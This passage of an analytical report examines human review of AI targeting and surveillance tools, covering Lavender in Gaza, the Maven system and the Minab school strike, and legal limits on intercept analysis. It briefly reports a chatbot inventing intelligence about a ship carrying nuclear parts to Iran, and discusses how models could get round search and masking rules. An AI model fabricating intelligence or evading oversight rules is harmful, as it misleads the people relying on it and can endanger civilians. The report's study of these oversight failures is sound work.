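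Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the army may be describing how the tools are supposed to work, while the officers describe how soldiers used them in the first weeks. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Soldiers could follow a rule requiring an independent examination even if the examination was so short that it achieved almost nothing.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. It reported that target vetting, the separate check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, took analysts between three minutes and five hours per recommendation. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support it, and two people said that the army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division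 sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, who ran the experiment on West Point cadets, mention the dispute in a footnote that cites only the Washington Post investigation. They call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement, but say the controversy is outside the scope of their paper.

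That investigation supports the second half of their claim better than the first. Reviews lasting three minutes to five hours show that 20 seconds was not the general practice. But the same article also describes cases where the only check was whether the target was male, and cases with no check at all, so it does not show that B. was wrong about his own work. The commanders' role is well supported, and B. himself described superiors who moved the threshold and accepted a known error rate. A commander who accepts one wrong name in ten and demands more targets largely determines how carefully analysts check each name.

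Staff numbers alone don't explain the shortest checks. The Post's sources said about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock. If each spent eight hours a day on vetting, they would have had 2,400 hours a day between them. They could then have spent three minutes on each of the 37,000 names in less than a day, or an hour on each in about 15 days. Vetting the names would have taken longer than this because the soldiers also vetted buildings and some had other jobs. Even so, the army could probably have made longer checks if it had been willing to strike more slowly.

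Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single air strike, and that the army now approves hundreds a week. At 20 person-days per strike, giving 200 strikes a week the same review would occupy nearly 600 people with no days off.

#### How well supported the 20 seconds are

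The 20-second figure comes from one man's account of how he worked. Abraham says he normally wants at least three sources for a claim when he has only testimony, and often uses four or five. Several officers, however, supported the broader claim that the only required check was on the target's sex.

The sources also disagree about how long this went on. By one account, approval to rely on Lavender's lists came two weeks into the war. An officer, E., said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another source said the army began to track everyone on the lists a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Abraham has since said that checking that the target was male remained the only supervision for many months. Different units may have had different rules, but these accounts make it impossible to estimate how many people died after a 20-second check.

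Elliott tries to measure haste from the army's announcements, which said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would allow about 17 minutes of a lawyer's attention per target. But these strikes took place more than a week before the reported approval of Lavender, and some were on sites the army already knew, so the pace of the bombing is little evidence of how soldiers checked Lavender.

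Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article that a lawyer need not review every target in a large war, and that readers should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. His first objection further weakens the calculation, and his second applies to nearly everything known about Lavender, including the Post's figures.

Anonymous sources may want to ease their conscience, damage a commander or boast. Reporters also choose what to print. Abraham says he never publishes most of what his sources tell him, because his investigations concentrate on exposing war crimes. Israel's military censor reviews articles on security matters before publication and can remove passages, and the publication is not allowed to reveal what was cut. The censor's approval does not guarantee that an article is accurate, and the missing passages could make the army look better or worse.

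Abraham points out that larger newspapers later confirmed much of his reporting. This gives it some support, but outsiders can't tell whether the newspapers spoke to different people or to some of his sources. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, warns that the reporting remains very limited and hard to verify.

### Mistranslations that people caught or missed

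An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a machine had once mistranslated the Arabic word for "payment", which is also the word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. He said the person checking the translation did not notice at first, and that the mistake could have put people who were discussing payments on target lists. The officer said he caught it because he happened to be there.

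The army says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone call used to identify a target. In this case somebody did review the translation, so the rule was apparently followed, but the reviewer missed the error and a second person caught it by luck. Reviewers in the experiments on machine advice accepted between 8% and 60% of wrong suggestions, so one reviewer's miss is not surprising. A planned second check for words with a dangerous alternative meaning would have been more dependable than a colleague noticing by chance.

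The same officer said the system had treated a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, found in several people's files, as incriminating. It was a list of at least 1,000 school students taking an exam. He said there was no other evidence against the people whose files contained it, and they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not looked. Anyone who read Arabic could have recognized the list by opening it, but a reviewer who saw only that a file contained a suspicious document could not have caught the error.

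Intercepted calls raised the same difficulty. A person's profile showed the time of each call and the callers' names and numbers, but officers had to take an extra step to hear the audio or see a translated transcript. The officer worried that soldiers, some of them under 20, would jump to conclusions when under pressure to find targets quickly.

The software also had trouble with code words. Hamas members often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, according to a person who spoke to The Washington Post. The software couldn't tell which meaning was intended. If it flagged every mention, analysts would have to review ordinary conversations about fruit, and if it ignored the word, they would miss references to bombs. An analyst who knows the speakers might be able to infer the meaning from the rest of the call.

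Unit 8200 had fewer Arabic specialists by the time the war began. Three people told the Post that the unit had cut them in favour of engineers under its commander, Yossi Sariel, and other intelligence leaders. Sariel had argued in his book on human-machine teams that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language analysts within five years. Two former commanders partly blamed the emphasis on technology for the failure to act on warnings before 7 October.

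Israeli police had made a mistaken arrest years earlier because of an unchecked translation. Euronews (2017) reported that a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank had posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and police arrested him. They discovered the mistake by questioning him and released him after a few hours, but someone targeted in a strike would have no chance to explain.

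These cases can't show how often translations went wrong. The accounts of the grenade grip and the exam list both come from one officer, who could describe only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

### Measured against the four conditions

The army's rules, as it describes them, largely provide for time, access, authority and independence. The reported practice often did not.

| Condition | Rule or normal practice | What soldiers and former officers described |
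|---|---|---|
| Time | Individual examination of each target | From 20 seconds to five hours |
| Access | An Arabic speaker reviews translated calls | An extra step to reach the audio or transcript |
| Authority | Officers and lawyers can reject a target | Some officers told in effect to treat a high score as an order |
| Independence | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence | Cut to one, and sometimes to none |

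Authority is the most disputed of the four. Elliott reports that Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, say lawyers and commanders sometimes reject proposed targets and send them back. But Mimran has also said that some people may be afraid to contradict the machine and turn out to be wrong. A reviewer who needs a good reason to reject a target but not to approve one has little real authority when superiors are shouting for targets.

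The loss of independent evidence may have mattered more than the loss of time. Suppose that ten of every 100 names are wrong, and that each piece of human-derived intelligence alone would expose 70% of the mistakes. About one wrong name would go undetected with two such pieces, three with one piece, and all ten with none. The 70% figure is invented, and the result for two pieces assumes that the two have unrelated errors.

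According to The Washington Post, individual analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. One former official doubted that even the person writing the report always knew which were which.

In ordinary work with intercepts, an analyst who wrongly passes a call to a colleague usually wastes a few minutes of the colleague's time, whereas the same error in targeting can kill a family. The reports from Gaza contain almost nothing about omission errors, such as militants whom Lavender scored too low or calls the language software left unflagged. Soldiers saw the names the software gave them, and nobody has described a check on the names it left out.

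Even when a strike is known to be a mistake, it can be impossible to tell which step went wrong. In November 2023 an Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother as they fled by car. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to the Associated Press that it was a mistake. An intelligence officer said that AI had probably picked out a residence and that people then decided to strike, but that the error could have happened at any point. The army denied using AI during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

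Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the Israeli army used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. If the army's systems recorded when a reviewer opened and approved each name, the army could publish how long reviews took, how often reviewers opened the underlying intelligence, and how many names they rejected. This could settle part of the dispute over Lavender without exposing the army's sources.

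## Reporting on the Iran war and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American databases still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, were using a decision-support system called the Maven Smart System. People have argued ever since about how much the system contributed to the strike.

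The targeting in the Minab case relied on satellite images and databases, and nobody has traced the error to an intercept. The case is still relevant to the review of intercepts because the reviewers had more items than they could check and relied on records that others had compiled. Soldiers in Gaza described looking only briefly at the names that Lavender marked, whereas in the Minab case an analyst had looked carefully seven years before the strike and noticed the important detail.

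### What Maven does

Palantir, an American software company, developed Maven to speed up intelligence analysis and strike planning. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions a strike needs. *Palantir CEO* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), an article on an investment website, lists drone footage, satellite imagery and signals intelligence among Maven's inputs, so intercepts presumably reach it, though it is unclear in what form. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons.

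Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which runs inside Maven. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Claude picks out points of interest for military intelligence but does not create targets. These accounts may describe the same work, since a list of points of interest becomes a list of proposed targets once somebody ranks it.

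Claude probably didn't find the Minab site. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and was probably on a list the United States has compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on file.

Palantir's software can automate nearly everything around the decision to strike. The defence publisher Janes spoke with company representatives in May 2026 and reported that a person can approve a target and leave the system to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. If everything else is automated, the only human review is whatever that person checks before approving.

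According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old and have little to do with Minab, where the software received a record that already listed the school as a military site, rather than mistaking the school for a barracks in a photograph.

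### A thousand targets in a day

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. The article summarises a September Bloomberg investigation, for which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry spoke anonymously.

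Staff had been building the target list for years, so the pace of the strikes does not show how quickly targets were checked. A target that someone verified thoroughly in January might need only a brief check in February. But Bloomberg's sources said the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time for additional confirmations.

Maven also appeared to reduce the number of people needed for targeting. *Integrated AI*, a web essay, quotes the Palantir architect Chad Wahlquist as saying that targeting which would normally take 2,000 intelligence officers now takes 20. This is a vendor's figure, not a count of the people who worked on the Iranian list. If 2,000 people each worked eight hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they could spend 16 hours on each target. Twenty people could spend less than ten minutes. Much of the time saved may come from chores such as copying coordinates from one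 program to another, which can be cut without harm. The danger is that the savings also removed time when a person would have looked at the picture again and seen a playground.

Pressure from Pentagon leaders determined which records got that attention. CNN reported in July that they had pushed junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. Summarizing that report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, 袁 (2026) explains that staff updated "high-level" targets first. These were mobile targets, such as aircraft and missile launchers, which posed the most immediate threat to American forces. Many "low-level" targets still had old information when the bombing began, some of it ten years out of date.

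This order of priority was partly sensible. Old information about a missile launcher is useless because the launcher has moved, and a launcher that survives the first day can kill American troops. But the order accounted only for the danger of leaving a target alone, not for the harm a strike would do if the record was wrong. A list that accounted for both would have put a fixed building in a town near the top if nobody had updated its entry for years.

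### How the school stayed on file as a military site

The school building was originally part of the Guard's base. Satellite images show the two in one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017, according to Torpey, and describes a 2018 image showing painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Officials briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school. It is unclear exactly when the school opened there, but by the time of the war the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

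American planners draw their targets from a database called MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

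In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB. The people who later prepared the strike never saw the note. The failure resembles one before the Fort Hood shooting, when FBI reviewers read Nidal Hasan's later messages without linking them to his first two.

It is less clear what the analyst wrote. Bloomberg reported that the analyst spotted changes and logged remarks about them. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst seems to have identified the building as a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). A busy reader might have ignored a note that only mentioned a new wall, even in the right database. But if the note contained the word "school", a working connection between the two systems would probably have been enough to save the children, because planners remove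 schools from target lists.

Others reviewed the building several times after that, and nobody corrected the entry. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, its age can't fully explain the error, since the pitch and the playground markings were visible in 2018. CNN's sources described the information on the school as about ten years old, which would put it before the markings but around the time of the fence. In either case, a second or third reviewer who opens the same record and sees the same label adds very little, because their review isn't independent of the earlier ones.

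### The checks that might have caught it

The Pentagon keeps a no-strike list of places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 as a branch chief, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. The office was working on updates, but the work stopped because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office's size.

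The department's teams that try to prevent civilian deaths also shrank by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. At an hour per target, ten people would review 1,000 targets in about two and a half working weeks, which is feasible for a list that takes years to build, but one person would need 25 weeks.

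Target vetting is optional under American doctrine. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. The official was describing what commanders should do, so the comment is only weak evidence that CENTCOM's commanders ordered vetting.

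People would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would commonly have sent the target for analysis by software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The comparison would have revealed the new walls, but a reviewer would request it only if something already looked wrong, and a reviewer with an old picture and a military label had little reason to be suspicious.

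Senior commanders did have a more general warning. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that they bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". According to the Xinhua summary, both MIDB and MARS carried these warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

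Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon AI programme Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. The shortage of skilled reviewers therefore began before the staff cuts and the current software.

### The strike and the death toll

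28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, teachers called parents and asked them to collect their children early. Some families had already left when the missiles hit. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

Torpey reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, while Just Security describes three missiles striking the compound. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings there but could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself.

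Airwars, a London group that documents civilian deaths, has made the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead by name and puts the total at no more than 168. Of those it named, 123 were children aged 13 or younger. The other 34 were adults, including 26 school staff and five parents.

Iranian figures are higher and differ slightly from one another. The Associated Press gives state media's figure as 168 deaths in total, while CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives it as 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The government had a stake in the number, and the national football team wore "#168" pins at the World Cup. But Airwars could not visit the site, and a list of names gives only a minimum death toll.

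### People, data or software

Within two weeks, the press reported preliminary findings that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said the staff who compile target lists had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not entered it. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have prevented it.

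The Bloomberg investigation in September added to this account without withdrawing any of it. Its sources described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery, and too much reliance on Maven by some people at CENTCOM. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

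Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. These statements answer the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but not the charge that people trusted it to do something it didn't do, which can happen even when software works as designed. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has said publicly whether it should have told users what Maven did not check.

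The evidence against the database is much stronger than the evidence against Maven. Planners would have removed the school from the list if its entry had been correct. The entry would still have been wrong without Maven, and human reviewers had already missed the error several times. A slower process might have given someone another chance to check the entry, but nobody can say whether they would have done so. Maven's most likely contribution was to let a small staff put many more old records in front of commanders in the time available.

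Investigators appointed by the United Nations found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. President Trump has said that he doesn't think the United States was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### Treating silence as a check

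If Bloomberg's sources are right about what users expected, this was an omission error. An analyst who believes Maven flags stale records will take the lack of a flag as evidence that a record is current. The lack of a flag should reassure them only if Maven really does flag stale records.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 target records are stale, and the analyst thinks Maven flags nine out of ten stale records and never flags a current one. If no flags appear, the analyst expects about five stale records on the list. But if Maven does not check for age at all, it flags none of them and all 50 remain, while the analyst no longer sees a reason to look for them.

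The same strike also involved a commission error, because people acted on Maven's recommendation of the site. The two kinds of error are likely to occur together when a program proposes targets and its users believe it also checks them.

CNN's account complicates this explanation because commanders who bypassed a warning knew that the records were old. Both accounts could still be true. The commanders who saw the warnings may not have been the staff who trusted Maven, and the warnings were in separate databases. It would help to know whether Maven users could see them. If the warnings were lost when a record moved from the databases to Maven, users had some excuse for assuming that the record was sound.

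The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. If both databases attached the same alert to most Iranian targets, it gave nobody a reason to single out the school. Staff under pressure to produce targets could then have clicked past it, as clinicians do with most drug warnings. Drug warnings are often insignificant, but these alerts seem to have been right, so the proper response to seeing them on hundreds of records was to strike fewer targets on the first day.

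All of this comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to a contractor or to their superiors. No one has established that the people who handled the Minab record were among those who expected Maven to catch the problem.

### A mistaken record in an intercept system

Intercept systems also contain records that go out of date. Suppose the number in Aden belonged to an arms smuggler in 2016, and the phone company has since given it to a barber. A linguist records the change in a tool that does not update the targeting list, so the filter keeps collecting every call to the barber. A language model that uses the list will rate those calls as important, and may summarise the one from Lyon as a message to a smuggler about a cousin's journey. The transcript and translation could be perfect, and an analyst who checked the summary against the recording would find nothing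 wrong.

This part of the Minab case generalizes best. Reviewers tend to check each new item but assume the background record is correct, and an automated system spreads any old mistake in that record to every item that depends on it.

Other parts of the case are less relevant to intelligence filtered by language models. Anyone with a web browser could have found the school, but public sources seldom show what two people on a private call meant. A database of buildings has no equivalent of the errors that worry users of machine transcripts, such as a missing "don't". The case also provides no evidence about the items a filter discards, since the school was an item that the system wrongly passed on. And nobody has published how many of the 1,000 or more targets on the first day had outdated records, so this one disaster can't show how often the process failed.

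A separate episode in the same region was closer to ordinary intelligence work. According to Torpey, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a report of a Chinese-flagged ship carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship. A later check apparently stopped the operation.

### What the military has examined since

After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and analysts completed them for Minab within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this third stage for Minab by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

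A US official told Cohen that the formal inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Another of Cohen's sources disagreed and linked the decision to an earlier dispute over the previous year's strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A DIA assessment had contradicted the president's claim that those strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. If analysts believe an unwelcome finding can end a career, they have the access to check a strike but little authority.

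The inquiry's findings went to CENTCOM in April. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). No news of a release had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers have access to the interviews with the people involved, so colleagues still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

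### Whether the new checks are independent

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described civilian protection as a company focus.

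So Maven now does roughly what some of its users wrongly believed it did before. Whether this is an independent check depends mainly on the evidence it uses. Software that rereads the same records can find a contradiction between two entries, but it can't detect that both are ten years old and wrong. It could catch that error by comparing the entries with a separate source, such as a current map, a recent satellite image or the school's own website. At Minab, that comparison would very probably have caught the error. The added open-source information is therefore the most promising of the changes.

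The check will also affect how carefully reviewers look. Suppose reviewers alone catch 60% of stale records and the software catches 70%. If their misses are unrelated and the reviewers work as carefully as before, 12% of stale records get through. If the reviewers stop looking and rely on the software, 30% get through, which is still better than the 40% they missed on their own. But if they could have caught 80% unaided, relying on the software would make the process worse, because 30% would get through instead of 20%. Reviewers can now reasonably expect Maven to flag a bad record, so they will find it harder to question one that it misses.

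The news that the software has caught some anomalies doesn't show how many it missed. The Pentagon could find out by planting known errors in a test copy of the database, such as a few real schools labelled as barracks, and counting how many the software finds and how many the reviewers find without it.

Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders make the decisions. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so if it flags a building as a school, a person still has to change the entry in MIDB. Until someone does, the warning is in one system while the old label remains in another, as happened with the analyst's remarks in 2019.

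## Legal rules and what overseers have found

American military doctrine makes target vetting optional, so a commander can skip it. Agencies that hold intercepts have less choice, because statutes, court orders and directives limit how long they may keep a call and who may search for it, and specify what a report based on it must contain. Most of these rules were written before language models, on the assumption that a person reads the call, types the search or signs the form.

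### Two American powers to collect

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies obtain the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. When these foreigners talk to Americans, the agencies collect the Americans' messages too. There were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Patel, who analysed how language models affect these rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's procedures every year but does not choose the targets.

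The other power, Executive Order 12333, is broader. It permits bulk collection abroad with no particular target, and no court supervises it. Under one such programme the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and that the court reportedly issued the latest one in March 2026 for a year. The old rules and the court's oversight continue until that order expires. After that, unless Congress passes a new law, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior senators have asked the administration to prepare an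 executive order to fill the gap if necessary. That could move some collection from court-approved rules to rules the executive branch writes for itself.

### Retention, masking and search terms

Both powers come with minimisation rules, which govern how long agencies may keep data about Americans, who may search it and whether reports may name them. Patel argues that language models undermine all three protections, most of all under the executive order, where the rules are weakest.

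Agencies must normally delete information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised intelligence purpose. This rule has limited what agencies keep largely because they lacked the staff to look for reasons to keep most of the material. A model could read all of it and draft a reason for keeping every item. If it drafted 5,000 reasons a day, an official who did nothing but review and sign them for eight hours would have less than six seconds for each.

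This is a prediction, and Patel names no agency that works this way. The same software could also find Americans' private calls that have no intelligence value and delete them early. But Dutch agencies have already done something similar to the prediction without a language model. Dutch law gave them about a year and a half to pick out the relevant parts of certain bulk datasets, and they declared whole datasets relevant instead. In 2022 their oversight committee, the CTIVD, ordered them to destroy five of these datasets. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years because it did not follow the rules on review and deletion. Neither case provides a breach rate for automated analysis, because the overseers judged whole datasets and systems instead of sampling individual items.

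When a report masks an American's name, it uses a label such as USP1, and the agency that wrote the report logs any request for the name. Suppose one report mentions that USP1 teaches engineering in Ohio, another that her brother lives in Aden, and another that she flew to Cairo on 3 May. A model that reads all three may be able to name her, though it may also name the wrong person. Nobody would have requested the name, so there might be no record, but it could still influence whom the FBI investigates. An analyst with a search engine could always do this for one person, but a model can do it for every masked name in the file.

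Searches for Americans in Section 702 data have the most detailed rules. Before an FBI employee searches for an American's name, number or email address, they must write down the facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence, and an FBI attorney must approve it. The system records the search term, the date and the user. These requirements apply once someone enters an identifier, but an analyst could ask a language model to find the organisers of a protest. The model might identify an American whom nobody had searched for by name and who never used the word "protest".

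Part of this gap predates language models. A keyword search for "sarin" also returns the communications of Americans who used the word, but it does not count as a search for any of them. But a question to a model can describe one person without identifying them, such as "the woman in Ohio who called the man in Lyon". American law defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications. It is unclear whether this definition covers such a question, or each search the model might then write itself. If the court has considered AI in this programme, its analysis is classified.

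### Whether a model can cite its sources

American analysts also have to follow rules about the quality of their reports. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires a report to describe how reliable its sources are and to separate what is known from what the analyst infers. Directive 206 requires citations, so that readers can find and check the sources.

Patel doubts that a language model could comply. Its output comes from statistical patterns in an enormous amount of training text, so nobody can reliably trace a statement to the material that produced it. It may also answer the same question differently the next time.

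This objection applies to a model that answers from its training alone. If an analyst asks a chatbot who smuggles arms through Aden and it gives a name, the answer may not be based on any document. But for most triage tasks, the agency gives the model the intercepts. For large collections, Patel mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model answers from them and cites them. A summary of the Lyon call that links to the recording gives the reader as much to check as a human's summary with the same link. The objection that the model's answers change is weaker, because two analysts would also write different reports about the same calls, and each would only have to show where the statements came from.

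However, a cited source may itself be a faulty machine translation. If a report on the sisters' call cited the mistaken translation about an attack, it would present as fact what two programs had inferred from a bad phone line. To meet Directive 203 in substance, the report would also have to say that software transcribed and translated the call, and how well that software handles the dialect. An agency could add such a note automatically.

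Software can confirm in a second that a page summarising 300 calls contains 40 working links, but a linguist needs two hours and 40 minutes to play those 40 calls, at four minutes each. The citations protect readers only if somebody opens them. Patel considers the benefits of retrieval unproven in intelligence work and notes that the government has not disclosed whether it uses the technique. Models can meet the requirement to cite, though, so it is too strong to conclude that they can't meet the standards.

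### Bulk interception in European law

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them for a short time.
2. It applies selectors, such as phone numbers, to what it has kept.
3. Analysts examine the communications that the selectors pick out.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them with others.

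The court held that both the intrusion on privacy and the need for safeguards grow as the process goes on. It ruled against Britain because nobody independent of the government had authorised the interception, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and staff could use a selector linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

The British law in that case limited which intercepts could be "read, looked at or listened to" by the people who received them. A language model doesn't fit this scheme well. If it transcribes and summarises every call before the agency applies any selectors, it will have examined everybody's conversations at the stage the court considered least intrusive. The agency could reply that the serious intrusion begins when a person looks. The judgment gives some support to both sides. The court held that the right to privacy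 applies at every stage and called for "end-to-end safeguards", but it had in mind software that matched selectors and could not summarise a conversation.

Britain has since replaced that law with the Investigatory Powers Act. Privacy International concluded in November 2026 that the new Act leaves serious gaps in how it covers AI, and that agencies can get exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It wants some uses of AI banned outright, especially automated decision-making. The group has limited information about what the agencies do with AI. This matters less for its legal conclusions, since anyone can read the statutes, but it means the group can't show how often an agency has used an exemption.

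The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

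The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency's triage falls outside it. Losing the duty about awareness probably matters little, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training in AI. The rule about two people would be more useful for intercepts. In Gaza, a second person caught the mistranslation of "payment" only because he happened to be there.

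Dutch law forbids intelligence agencies to take measures against a person based solely on the results of automated analysis. The word "solely" makes this rule easy to satisfy. Under such a rule, the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could argue that his approvals were not based solely on automated analysis.

### What auditors found in the FBI's searches

The best figures on whether people follow such rules come from the FBI. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes years of improper searches of Section 702 data and a marked improvement since. In 2018, the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Even so, FBI staff later ran searches on more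 than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on people arrested during the 2020 protests, and on members of Congress.

Many of the improper searches were run as "batch jobs", in which a user submits a long list of names with one justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches. A model that writes its own searches could do the same, possibly without a person seeing the list.

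The FBI's systems had also searched Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, to reduce the risk of missing a threat, so some staff searched it without meaning to. In 2021 the FBI reversed this default and required an attorney's approval for large batches of searches. Its searches for Americans fell from about 2.96 million in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 the next year, and to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The first figure was unusually high because of one investigation into foreign hackers. Still, the fall began after these two changes, and the new default did not require staff to be more careful.

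Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division check the searches. They reviewed every search that the FBI labelled as concerning an American, and some of the others.

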